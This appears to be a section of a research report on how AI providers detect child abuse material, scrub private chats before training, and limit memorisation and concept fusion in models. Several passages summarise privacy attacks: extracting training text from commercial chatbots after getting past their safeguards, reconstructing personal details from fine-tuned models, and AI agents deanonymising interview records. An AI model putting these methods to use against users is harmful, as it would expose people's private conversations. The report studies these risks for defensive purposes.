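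Human reviewers also have difficulty judging age. The Canadian specialists who checked the LAION-5B matches marked some pictures as impossible to classify, and NCMEC has its analysts record an estimated age range instead of an exact age. Mai and colleagues separate CSAM from NCII by the "perceived age" of the person depicted, which a reviewer can judge, although two reviewers may disagree.

A provider has to act on a realistic AI-generated abuse image much as it would on a photograph, so a classifier can be useful even if it doesn't distinguish the two. The police do need to distinguish them, because a photograph may show a child who is in danger. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) describes Google classifiers that tag likely AI-generated files in reports to NCMEC. In 30 days they tagged about 50,000 files, roughly 6% of those they analysed.

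Google presents the tag as context for investigators, not as a final decision, and gives no error rate. A wrong tag on a real photograph could push an urgent case down the queue. Many pictures also don't fit either label. Kale and colleagues point out that when someone has partly edited a real abuse image with AI, it is hard to tell whether the result shows ongoing abuse, a victim the police have already rescued, or a deepfake.

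### Fiction, disclosure and abuse in text

Software that scores one message at a time can't tell a survivor's account from a passage in a novel or a sexual role-play when the words are nearly the same. Software that reads the whole conversation has a better chance, but chatbot conversations often contain few clues about why the person is writing.

Providers ban sexual stories about minors whether or not they are fictional, so their software doesn't have to decide whether a story is real. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* forbids sexualising minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay". OpenAI also bans users who try to get ChatGPT to write such stories, and reports them to NCMEC when apparent CSAM is involved. The software must still decide whether a passage sexualises the child or describes abuse for some other reason, a distinction that matters to novelists and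 survivors who write about abuse.

Some tools deliberately flag messages from victims. Thorn trained its text models partly on messages in which minors discuss sexual pictures they have taken of themselves. Flagging such messages is useful to a messaging service because the child may need help. But a chatbot provider that treated the same flag as evidence of an offence could ban a 15-year-old for asking what to do about a picture that someone is threatening to share.

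The figures for text are hard to apply to chatbots. Thorn's customers ran 318.5 million lines of text through its software in 2025, and it flagged 1.3 million, or about one in 245. That is more than 400 times the rate at which its classifiers flagged files. Customers may have mostly sent text they already suspected, or the software may flag text too readily, and the totals don't show which. Grooming detectors such as Yubo's look for one person manipulating another, but a chat with an AI may involve only one person, and nobody has shown that patterns learned from messages between people work on such chats.

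### Why progress is hard to measure

Developers usually compare classifiers by running them on the same public test set. Kale and colleagues report that no such set exists for CSAM, since the law generally bars developers from holding it. Each company therefore tests on whatever it can lawfully use and chooses which results to publish. If one vendor claims 99% precision and another 95%, the second may still have the better tool, because its test may have contained harder pictures or fewer illegal ones.

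Developers often rely on stand-in tasks, such as detecting adult nudity or finding children in ordinary photographs. These are lawful and easy to repeat, but a tool can do well on both and still fail on real abuse images, for the reason Thorn gives. Similarly, Kale and colleagues warn that the prompts researchers invent may not resemble what offenders write.

In some cases a company may be allowed to keep numerical features from abuse images it has detected on its own service. These are long lists of numbers, produced by an existing image model, that summarise each picture's content. The company reports the picture and trains a small classifier on the numbers, so it can use real examples without storing abuse images. But nobody can tell from the numbers whether a reviewer mislabelled the original picture. Numbers from one image model are also generally useless to another, so a company that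 switches to a better model may have to start again.

Working with a reporting hotline avoids most of these problems, since hotlines can give other organisations limited, secure access to the images they hold. A hotline could run several companies' classifiers on the same files and publish the results. The hotline's files would still differ from chatbot uploads, because people had already reported them as suspicious. A useful test would need to mix these files with a very large number of ordinary pictures.

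### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's painful genital swelling for the doctor, and his Android phone backed the pictures up to Google. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), which calls him Mark, describes how Google flagged the pictures as abuse and reported him to the authorities without telling him. The police investigated. A father in Houston had a similar experience after photographing his son for a doctor.

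The police concluded that neither man had committed a crime. Google still closed both accounts permanently, according to Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*. Both fathers appealed without success. Mark had relied on Google for his email, photographs and phone plan.

The pictures came from phone backups, not chats, but a parent who sends a chatbot the same photograph would face the same kind of software. Human review, the second stage, also failed, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, stressed that Google's employees had made the mistake along with the algorithm. A reviewer who sees only the picture doesn't know that a doctor asked for it.

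Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Even if 99.9% of the closures were justified, about 270 people would have lost their accounts wrongly, and most of them would have been reluctant to tell a newspaper.

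Google says in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that its systems recognise harmless pictures, such as a child in the bath, and that trained staff review every newly flagged image before reporting it. The same review process failed Mark, so Google's account is reassuring only if the reviewers now have better information or instructions.

Users can now see a little more of how companies handle suspensions and reports. Under EU rules, Google publishes how many people appeal when it suspends an account over CSAM on the services the rules cover. It reinstated 10 accounts after 297 appeals in 2023, and 19 after 216 appeals in 2024. Anthropic notifies users whenever it reports them to NCMEC and lets them dispute the report by email, according to its *CSAM Detection and Reporting*. Mark received no such notice. A parent can also supply a doctor's letter with an appeal,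 but this helps only if the person who reads it has the authority to overrule the first reviewer, and by then the police may already have the report.

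## How is private but lawful content taken out of chats before training?

Providers can mask names and numbers, drop conversations on sensitive subjects, keep only a few chats from each user, or replace chats with summaries. They can also limit how much any one chat affects the model. Researchers have used real chats to measure what people disclose, but they have tested the masking tools mostly on invented text and the largest privately trained model on web data.

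### What people tell chatbots

WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gave free access to the models to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied 5,000 of the English conversations, taking only one from each internet address so that heavy users would not dominate the sample. They had GPT-4 label the sensitive topics in each conversation and checked some of the labels by hand.

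Their topics included sex, health, emotions, relationships, money, job and visa applications, religion and politics, and hobbies and habits. Almost 15% of the conversations touched on something sensitive that a tool looking for personal details would not cover. Health came up in 4.1%. A commercial detector also found names, addresses or similar details in more than 70% of the conversations, although WildChat's makers had already removed what their own software recognised. These details appeared in 48% of translation requests, perhaps because people paste in whole letters.

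The 70% figure overstates how much people reveal about themselves. The detector counted characters' names in stories and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But it also correctly identified a real passport number.

Detectors miss sensitive topics because they look for names and recognisable formats. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk for small regular doses, and the detector found nothing. An erotic story may reveal its author's desires without containing a real name or number.

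*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated for research. A model classified 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Work and education made up a quarter of those messages. By the paper's percentages, about one message in 170 concerned sex or dating, and one in 55 physical or mental health. These are shares of individual messages, so they can't be compared directly with WildChat's shares of whole conversations.

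### Sexual and romantic fiction

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) classified 573,453 English conversations from WildChat and found that 34% asked for fiction and 10% were sexually explicit. Romance was a common request. In more than 30 conversations, one user revised a story about a woman who travels back in time to stop her parents' forced marriage. The text doesn't show whether the marriage was invented.

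In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found 275,635 story requests in a larger release of WildChat, and 43.5% of them were explicit. The share was 27% among Gupta and colleagues' fiction conversations. The two teams counted different things, and Deshmukh and colleagues also included fetish content and body humour.

Two percent of WildChat's fiction users produced more than 80% of its fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. The 7.1% figure better describes what a typical user does, but a company that drew training chats at random from such a service would get a share closer to 34%.

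WildChat users are probably not typical of chatbot users. They reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for people who work with AI models, and needed no account. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that some used it to hide activity that OpenAI might have banned them for. That would inflate the share of erotic material, but a notice saying that chats may be published could also make people hold back real secrets. Chatbot companies could settle the question, but Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content.

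### Masking names and numbers

Suppose a user types: "I'm Ruth Okafor, 07700 900142. I teach Latin on an island with one school, and I'm pregnant by the head teacher. My husband runs the ferry. Should I tell him before my scan on 3 May?"

After masking, the message might read: "I'm NAME, PHONE NUMBER. I teach Latin on an island with one school, and I'm pregnant by the head teacher. My husband runs the ferry. Should I tell him before my scan on DATE?"

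A stranger can no longer ring her, but anyone on the island would know who she is.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which has a public version anyone can download, does this kind of masking. It uses the words on both sides of each item to check whether it belongs to one of eight types: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and passwords or other credentials. No type covers health, sex or relationships, so the filter isn't designed to mask Ruth's pregnancy.

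*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% precision and 98% recall on a standard test of invented text. However, the filter depends heavily on context. In short test sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home number" came first, but only 32% when the number stood alone.

The filter did worse on a test of medical and legal questions, the closest of these tests to what people confide in chatbots. Recall was 80% and precision 41%, partly because the test counted only the questioner's own details as personal. Training the filter further on a tenth of the test's training examples raised both to 96%. A provider could therefore get much better results by adapting the public version to its own chats.

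Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter's public version on 32 datasets, using F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only when precision and recall are both high. The filter scored 0.86 on invented personal data and 0.46 on medical questions. Presidio, Microsoft's free masking tool, scored 0.27 on the medical questions. Among types of personal data, the filter did worst on names, averaging 0.40.

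In Uppala's test, the filter scored below 0.05 on Persian and Ukrainian text. De Bourcy and colleagues report that in OpenAI's test it found 86% of personal details in Arabic and 89% in Russian. The tests differed in material as well as language. Uppala used general text about named people, many of them presumably public figures, whom the filter is designed to leave alone, while OpenAI used invented private details. Neither test used chats, so it remains unclear how well the filter would protect someone chatting in Ukrainian.

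### Why a masked chat can still identify someone

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who already knows a little about a WildChat conversation could find it after the data had been cleaned. They reworded three facts from a conversation and had software search the cleaned collection for the match. They also had a model rate how well the cleaned text read.

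| Treatment | Correct matches | Text quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 4.1 |
| Microsoft's commercial masking tool | 82% | 3.6 |
| AI removes personal details, then paraphrases | 74% | 3.5 |
| AI guesses personal traits and removes the clues, three times over | 65% | 3.5 |

The test represents a jealous husband better than it represents a stranger, because the searcher starts with facts from the conversation. Ruth's husband would know about the school, the ferry and perhaps the scan, and masking would do little to stop him from finding the rest.

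AI systems that search the web also make it easier for strangers to identify people from text. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, invented 822 interviews based on public facts about real people and asked AI systems to name the person behind each. When the researchers masked the names in a sample of the interviews that the systems could trace, at least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, cutting average accuracy by half, but a model trained on such text would also learn the false facts.

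The people in that test had all posted about themselves and had web pages, which makes them easier to find than most chatbot users. The rate was much lower for real interviews. Wen and Li could verify matches for 43, or 3.4%, of the 1,250 anonymised interviews Anthropic published with professionals about their use of AI. In an earlier search of the same collection, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they describe projects they have also published. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also traced some redacted records of people's conversations with AI to specific individuals.

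A provider also has an advantage over strangers in identifying who wrote a chat, because it holds the user's other chats. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) removed users' identities from recent chats and tried to match them to older ones by similarity. They correctly matched at least one chat for 50–75% of people using coding assistants and up to about 10% of WildChat users. Rewriting the text to disguise its style did little to prevent matches.

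The coding result comes from only about 30 people, who may have kept returning to the same projects. The WildChat matches would be of little practical use, because at that setting the method also wrongly matched 10% of users who had no older chats. Still, separating chats from accounts does not necessarily make the chats anonymous to the provider.

Removing the sentences in which people describe themselves also leaves clues about them. Zaman and Garimella did this, then had a model guess each user's country and gender from the remaining text. It usually got the country right, often from the first 5% of a person's chat history. But it misidentified half of the women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects.

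Private details are even harder to remove from photographs. Privacy Filter works only on text, where a sentence still makes sense with NAME in place of a real name. If Ruth sent a mirror selfie of her pregnancy, a provider could blur her face, but a tattoo, the bedroom or her body might still identify her to someone who knows her. Blurring all of that would leave almost nothing to learn from, so dropping intimate pictures is the safer choice.

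### Dropping whole conversations

A topic filter would delete Ruth's whole chat because it mentions pregnancy and an affair. It might also delete a message such as "How do I explain a miscarriage to my six-year-old?", which identifies nobody and would be a useful training example.

These filters wrongly flag some conversations and miss others. Gupta and colleagues' classifier for explicit conversations had 84% precision and 69% recall on 300 conversations they had labelled by hand. If those rates held across the collection, it wrongly flagged about 9,000 conversations and missed about 22,000. It read only the first three exchanges of each conversation, so it could not have caught a chat that turned sexual after that.

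Deshmukh and colleagues' classifier did better, with 97% recall and 90% precision on 100 hand-labelled prompts, though these were single requests, not long chats. They also found many explicit prompts in the part of WildChat that its makers had labelled "non-toxic". A filter built to catch abusive language can miss an affectionate sex scene, which may be the text the user would least want a stranger to read.

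Dropping sexual and medical chats also removes examples that would teach a model to handle them well. Developers can pay doctors and counsellors to write replacements. These would show good answers, but perhaps not how frightened people ask questions, with many of the relevant facts missing.

But training on intimate conversations can also make a model worse at protecting privacy. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 3,000 customer-support conversations, and the models' scores on a privacy test fell by 17% and 19%. Conversations about emotional situations also caused a large drop, while maths problems did not. The researchers attribute the effect to training that rewards attentive, personal help. A provider that keeps intimate chats to make its model more caring may therefore also make it less discreet, and would need to test for both.

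### Keeping a few chats from each user

Suppose a man asks on Monday about the side effects of his HIV medication, on Wednesday for a menu for his restaurant, and on Friday for a reference for a goalkeeper he coaches. Together these chats point to one person. If the provider keeps only one chat per user, it might keep the menu request and drop the HIV question. Even if it kept the HIV question, the chats about the restaurant and the goalkeeper would no longer be there to identify him.

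Limiting how many conversations each user contributes also keeps a few people from dominating the data. In WildChat, counting only one conversation per user removed most of the fiction without anyone deciding which stories were too private.

A cap doesn't protect Ruth, though, because her single message identifies her. The provider also has to keep chats linked to user accounts until it has made the selection. OpenAI's help page on training with chats doesn't mention a cap.

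### Summaries and synthetic chats

A provider can also replace a conversation with a short description. Ruth's message might become "The user asks when to tell a partner about a pregnancy", which nobody on the island could trace to her.

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude. According to Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Urania*, a model summarises each chat and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and releases shared descriptions of only the large groups. Another model checks the results for privacy. Liu and colleagues object that this protection depends on how well the models follow their instructions, which may change from one version to the next.

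Summaries are good for counting what people ask about, but they make poor training data for a chatbot. The summary of Ruth's message, for example, leaves out how she asked and the reply she found helpful.

A compromise is to train a model on real chats and have it write new ones. Xin and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They estimated that 17% of the original information could still be recovered from the synthetic chats, compared with 74% after commercial masking. The synthetic chats read slightly worse than the masked ones, and their mix of topics differed much more from the original. A newer model would probably write better chats, but it might also memorize more of the real ones.

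### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a calculation can depend on any one record. For training, the record might be a single chat, and the result is the finished model. Liu and colleagues give the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the training process, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible results. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely that one record can make a result, and delta (δ) is a tiny extra allowance. Ignoring δ, the record makes no difference when ε is 0 and can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely when ε is 2.

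Differential privacy changes how the model is trained and leaves the text of Ruth's chat as it is. Suppose a model trained without her chat had a 1 in 10,000 chance of telling a story like hers. With an epsilon of 2, adding her chat could raise that chance to about 7 in 10,000 at most. To achieve this, developers limit how much each example can change the model's weights, then add random noise to every adjustment.

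*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights that was trained with this method from start to finish. Its epsilon was at most 2, and the team could not detect any memorised text in a test with about a million training samples. But it performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On one quiz test it scored 11%, while an ordinary Google model of the same size scored 40%. The training data were web pages, code and scientific articles, so the result doesn't show how much performance a large chatbot would lose if a developer used the method to fine-tune it on conversations.

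The unit of protection matters as much as epsilon. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If Ruth discussed her pregnancy across ten such sequences, the guarantee for all ten together would allow a factor of 7.4 to the tenth power, or about 485 million, which is effectively no protection. A provider's promise about epsilon therefore means little unless the provider states whether the limit applies to a passage, a conversation or a person.

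Liu and colleagues' system, Urania, applies differential privacy to summaries. It adds noise to the size of each group of chats and to the keyword counts, then writes the summary from the keywords alone. Its privacy guarantee covers one conversation, but a provider could extend it to a whole person by keeping only one conversation from each user, which is a good reason to combine the two methods.

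When Xin and colleagues applied differential privacy to their synthetic WildChat conversations, at an epsilon of 3, text quality fell from 3.3 to 1.6 out of 5. The mix of topics matched the original less closely than an even spread across all topics would have. The share of information that could still be recovered fell only from about 17% to 12%. This test also used GPT-2, so the loss of quality may be smaller with a modern model.

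### What outsiders can check

OpenAI promises to take steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training datasets. Its help page gives no method or measurement, and any reduction, however small, would satisfy the wording. The release of Privacy Filter has made part of the process visible, since anyone can now see the eight types of information it detects and test it, as Uppala did.

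But OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work, and that version isn't public. Its recall on real chats could be much higher than the published figures for medical questions, or lower. Outsiders also can't see whether it runs on every chat chosen for training, or whether OpenAI drops chats like Ruth's because of their subject. OpenAI warns that the filter is "not an anonymization tool", so its description supports the claim that the filter reduces personal information, but not that the remaining chats are anonymous.

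Outsiders also can't confirm that Google separates chats from accounts, and the separation would not hide Ruth from a reviewer who knew the island. An opt-out is easier to understand, but users can't check that either.

An independent auditor could take a random sample of chats that a provider has cleaned, count the personal details left in them, and test how many of the users an AI system could identify. The provider could publish the resulting rates without releasing any chats. The audit would expose private conversations to more people, and web searches based on them could leak details to search companies. An auditor could avoid most of this exposure by working inside the provider's systems with volunteers' chats, though volunteers may not confide the things that most need protecting.

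## What does filtering the training data change in the finished model?

Every filter misses something, so some illegal or intimate material will reach the model. The model may then repeat a passage or picture from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. An image model can also combine things it learned separately, such as adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, which is called concept fusion. Filtering protects well against memorisation, because a model can't repeat a chat it never trained on, but much less well against concept fusion, because the material it combines is mostly lawful and common.

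The evidence comes mainly from web text, web pictures and published books. A few experiments used invented conversations, but none measured whether a commercial chatbot repeats its own users' chats.

### Early tests of memorisation

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They generated a large amount of text with it, picked out 1,800 samples that looked copied, and checked them with OpenAI's help. More than 600 matched the training data word for word. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, and phone and fax numbers.

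Some of the passages GPT-2 copied came from a single document, but the model may have trained on such a passage dozens of times. It went through its training data about 12 times, and a passage can occur more than once in a document. These cases therefore may not show that a model would copy a secret that appears once in a single chat.

Later tests were much larger. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) compared a billion tokens written by each of nine openly available models with the training data, and found copied passages at far higher rates than for GPT-2. One model with six billion weights eventually produced more than 30 million different copied passages.

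Image models also copy their training data. The 109 near copies of heavily duplicated pictures mentioned earlier come from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the researchers had deliberately searched among duplicated pictures.

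In one test, Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 training pictures that least resembled the rest of its data, each of which appeared there only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual pictures. The risk that a model will reproduce any single picture is therefore small but not zero, and it may be higher for a nude photograph that a filter misses, because the filter has removed most of the pictures like it.

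Removing duplicates doesn't fully prevent copying either. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, obtained near copies of training images from newer systems, including some whose makers had already removed duplicates.

### What happens to a text that appears once

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if its weights hold the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to write it out. Some memorised text may never come out, so a failed attempt to extract a text doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it.

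Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they call something a copy. Cooper rejects a recent claim that models can reproduce up to 90% of some books, because the measure behind it counted matches as short as five words, which can easily occur by chance. The 50-token standard makes sense for novels but fits private information poorly, because a phone number next to its owner's name is much shorter and repeating it could still do harm.

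Commercial models can reproduce very long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less.

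Harry Potter is a poor guide to what happens to a chat, because the web is full of copies and quotations of the books, while Ruth, the island teacher in the earlier example, wrote her message about her pregnancy only once. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences may be memorised, but that range doesn't help much either, because it doesn't separate text that occurs once from text that occurs a thousand times.

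The most useful experiment controlled the number of copies. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added book passages, biographies, chats and test questions to a large collection of web text, each up to 256 times, and trained models on the result. They then used several methods to tell the added texts from similar ones they had left out. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the best scores for their largest model, which had eight billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens:

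| Copies in the training data | Biographies | Book passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When a text appeared only once in the training data, the methods could barely detect whether the model had trained on it. Extracting a text from a model is harder than detecting that the model trained on it. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), researchers could sometimes identify the training texts almost perfectly from a model that reproduced none of them. They also found that for an average text, identification fails once the dataset is large enough relative to the model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper used a more powerful method on models of up to a billion weights, and its scores stayed below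 0.7 in practical settings.

Averages can hide exceptions. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) analyzes long passages that an open model called Comma had copied. Between 14% and 20% of the copied passages, depending on the type of prompt, began with a stretch of text that occurred only once in the training data. The chance that any one text gets copied can still be tiny, because most text in a large collection occurs only once.

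Wei and colleagues also tested chats directly, using staged dialogues in which people played invented characters. Given a description of a character, the model had to pick the right username out of ten. Its best result was 34%, for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had to pick the character from the username, it did little better than guessing.

So if a provider included Ruth's message once among trillions of words, the chatbot would be very unlikely to repeat it to a stranger. Commercial models are larger than those in the experiment, which increases memorisation, but they also train on far more text, which reduces it.

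Repetition is the main thing that could change this. Suppose a man begins every conversation by pasting in the same paragraph about his HIV treatment. If the provider selects 64 of his chats, that paragraph appears 64 times in the training data. Limiting the number of chats from each user or removing duplicates would prevent this. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on data with duplicates left in produced about ten times as much memorised text.

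### Why fine-tuning carries more risk

Chats often enter a model during fine-tuning, where memorisation is more likely because this stage comes late and uses much less data than pretraining. When Wei and colleagues added texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they added the same texts only during the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had spread them throughout. They suggest placing sensitive data early, but a provider can't easily do that with chats it uses for fine-tuning. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily repeat material from these later stages of training.

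*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) is closer to a chatbot provider's situation. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on small sets of medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details, then tried to recover a named person's email address, city or date of birth. They did substantially better when they knew even a little about the person's circumstances. A jealous husband would have that knowledge, but he would also need to see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which ordinary chatbot users normally can't.

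Short details are easier to recover than complete records. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports that when researchers gave specialised dialogue bots no context, up to 67% of the values they extracted, such as phone numbers, were real training data, compared with at most 26% of the complete records of what a user had asked for. When the researchers supplied part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for values and over 70% for complete records. These bots train on narrow sets of similar dialogues, so the figures are probably higher than they would be for a general chatbot.

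Text about one person can also expose another. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes models that began to reproduce people's email addresses after further training on text that contained only fragments of them, such as a name. After the researchers removed the overlapping text and retrained, the models no longer reproduced 167 of the 177 addresses they had found. A filter that looks only for complete email addresses would have missed those fragments.

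In an audit of its own models, reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google found no personal information in the output it classed as memorised. It also found that its newer models memorise less than its older ones. These results are reassuring about everyday use, but Google estimated the rates from a sample, which can miss rare events, and counted only matches above its detection threshold.

### How an image model combines separate ideas

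Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture fits the user's request. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) explains that these models learn which shapes, colours and textures go with which words. A model that has learned what giraffes and raincoats look like can therefore draw a giraffe in a raincoat, even if no such picture was in its training data. For the same reason, a model can produce CSAM without having trained on any.

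Kale and colleagues demonstrated the effect with portraits of celebrities. They trained image models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, on pictures of people in eyeglasses, with no picture that showed both. The models could still produce blonde people wearing eyeglasses, but only when they had trained on enough pictures of each kind. An imperfect filter might therefore still work if it pushed the number of pictures below that threshold. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for abuse images, and American law forbids generating them to find out.

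Developers still need to remove CSAM from the data, both because of the victims it shows and because a model learns most directly from real examples. But to prevent concept fusion, they also have to remove at least one of the concepts the model would combine. Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend keeping children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have pledged to follow their recommendations.

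### Filtering children out of image data

In December 2025, Cretu, Kireev and colleagues published a test of this approach, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Because they could not lawfully test whether a model would generate abuse material, they measured how easily it could produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses as a harmless stand-in for nudity because both can change how recognisable a person is and how young they look.

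The researchers trained models on two collections of web images, one of 2.3 million and the other of 34.3 million. For each collection, they trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering with the detector that had found 94% of children in their earlier comparison. They estimated that the detector missed at least 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller collection.

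The filter discarded 27% of the smaller collection, although only about 7% of the pictures in it showed children. People then judged whether each generated picture showed a child in glasses and how old the child looked.

Filtering made such pictures only slightly harder to produce. A user needed at most 12 requests to have a high chance of getting one. The children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models, typically about 15 instead of seven or eight, but an equivalent sexual picture of a 15-year-old would still be CSAM.

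The problem grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose a developer has a billion images, 50 million of which show children, and uses one of the two detectors that did best on the smaller collection:

| Detector | Pictures of children left in | Other pictures discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 94%, wrongly flags 35% | 3 million | about 330 million |
| Finds 88%, wrongly flags 11% | 6 million | about 105 million |

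Even with the more sensitive detector, 3 million pictures of children would remain, more than all the images in the researchers' smaller collection. The developer would also lose a third of the dataset without any benefit.

Filtering also changed other pictures. Models trained on the filtered data drew older women when asked for a "mother". Those trained on the larger collection, which contained only pictures with faces, had more trouble drawing a playground, and the women they drew looked more like paintings. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others.

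Glasses are an imperfect stand-in for CSAM. Most of the test pictures showed faces and clothed people, and the researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, so it might be harder for a model to produce. But they expect models trained on larger datasets to combine ideas more easily. They tested only filtering, whereas a company that runs its own image generator can also check requests and finished pictures.

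Better filters would help such a company. In earlier work that Cretu and colleagues cite, developers removed every picture of a person from the training data and then could not get the model to draw people at all. This is effective but makes the model far less useful. Cretu and colleagues also tried to get an older version of Stable Diffusion to draw a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No description worked, which suggests that a perfect filter can stop direct requests. But further training could add the character, so even a perfect filter gives no lasting protection once anyone can download the model and train it.

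### Does filtering work better for text?

Some of the evidence on text models is more encouraging. Kale and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, in which filtering the training data reduced language models' harmful abilities. According to Ó Ciardha and colleagues, O'Brien's team also found that filtered models were harder to tamper with afterwards, though tampering was still possible.

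The image results do not carry over directly to chat models. A model that writes text doesn't have to work out what an unfamiliar combination looks like, so one that knows about children and about sex could presumably write about both together. Filtering probably works better for specialised knowledge found in relatively few documents than for subjects as common as these. The image experiments also did not measure how much text a filter would have to catch. If a chatbot also makes pictures, the image results are relevant to the model that generates them.

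Leaving Ruth's message out of the training data ensures that the model can't repeat it. Leaving out every sexual conversation may make a chatbot less fluent in sexual writing, but it would not guarantee that the chatbot couldn't produce abusive text, because it may already have learned what it needs from the web and books during pretraining.

### What a provider can do after training

The surest remedy is to remove the material and train a new model from scratch. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2023 that training a single large image model costs millions of dollars. A provider that regularly releases new models can leave the material out of the next one at little extra cost, but people will keep using the old model in the meantime. If the old model can be downloaded, copies will remain even if the provider withdraws it or a regulator orders its deletion.

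A cheaper option is unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain material. Wei and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on their largest model, trying to remove half of the biographies and book passages they had inserted 256 times in its training data and keep the rest. No method made the model match one that had never trained on the removed texts without also damaging its knowledge of the texts it was supposed to keep. If a provider tried to remove one patient's chats this way, the model might get worse at answering other patients' questions.

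A provider would also find unlearning harder than the researchers did, because they had exact copies of the texts they wanted to remove and knew that the model had memorised them. A provider that has separated chats from user accounts may not be able to find Ruth's message in the training data. It would also be hard for her or an auditor to check whether the unlearning had worked, because tests can barely detect a text that appeared only once.

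CSAM is also hard to unlearn because the usual methods need examples of what the model should lose, and a company could normally use abuse images only through a hotline or the police. Without such an arrangement, a company that finds CSAM in a finished model's training data can retrain the model, withdraw it, or rely on checking what users request and what the model produces.

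## How long do providers keep chats, and who can make them keep or delete them?

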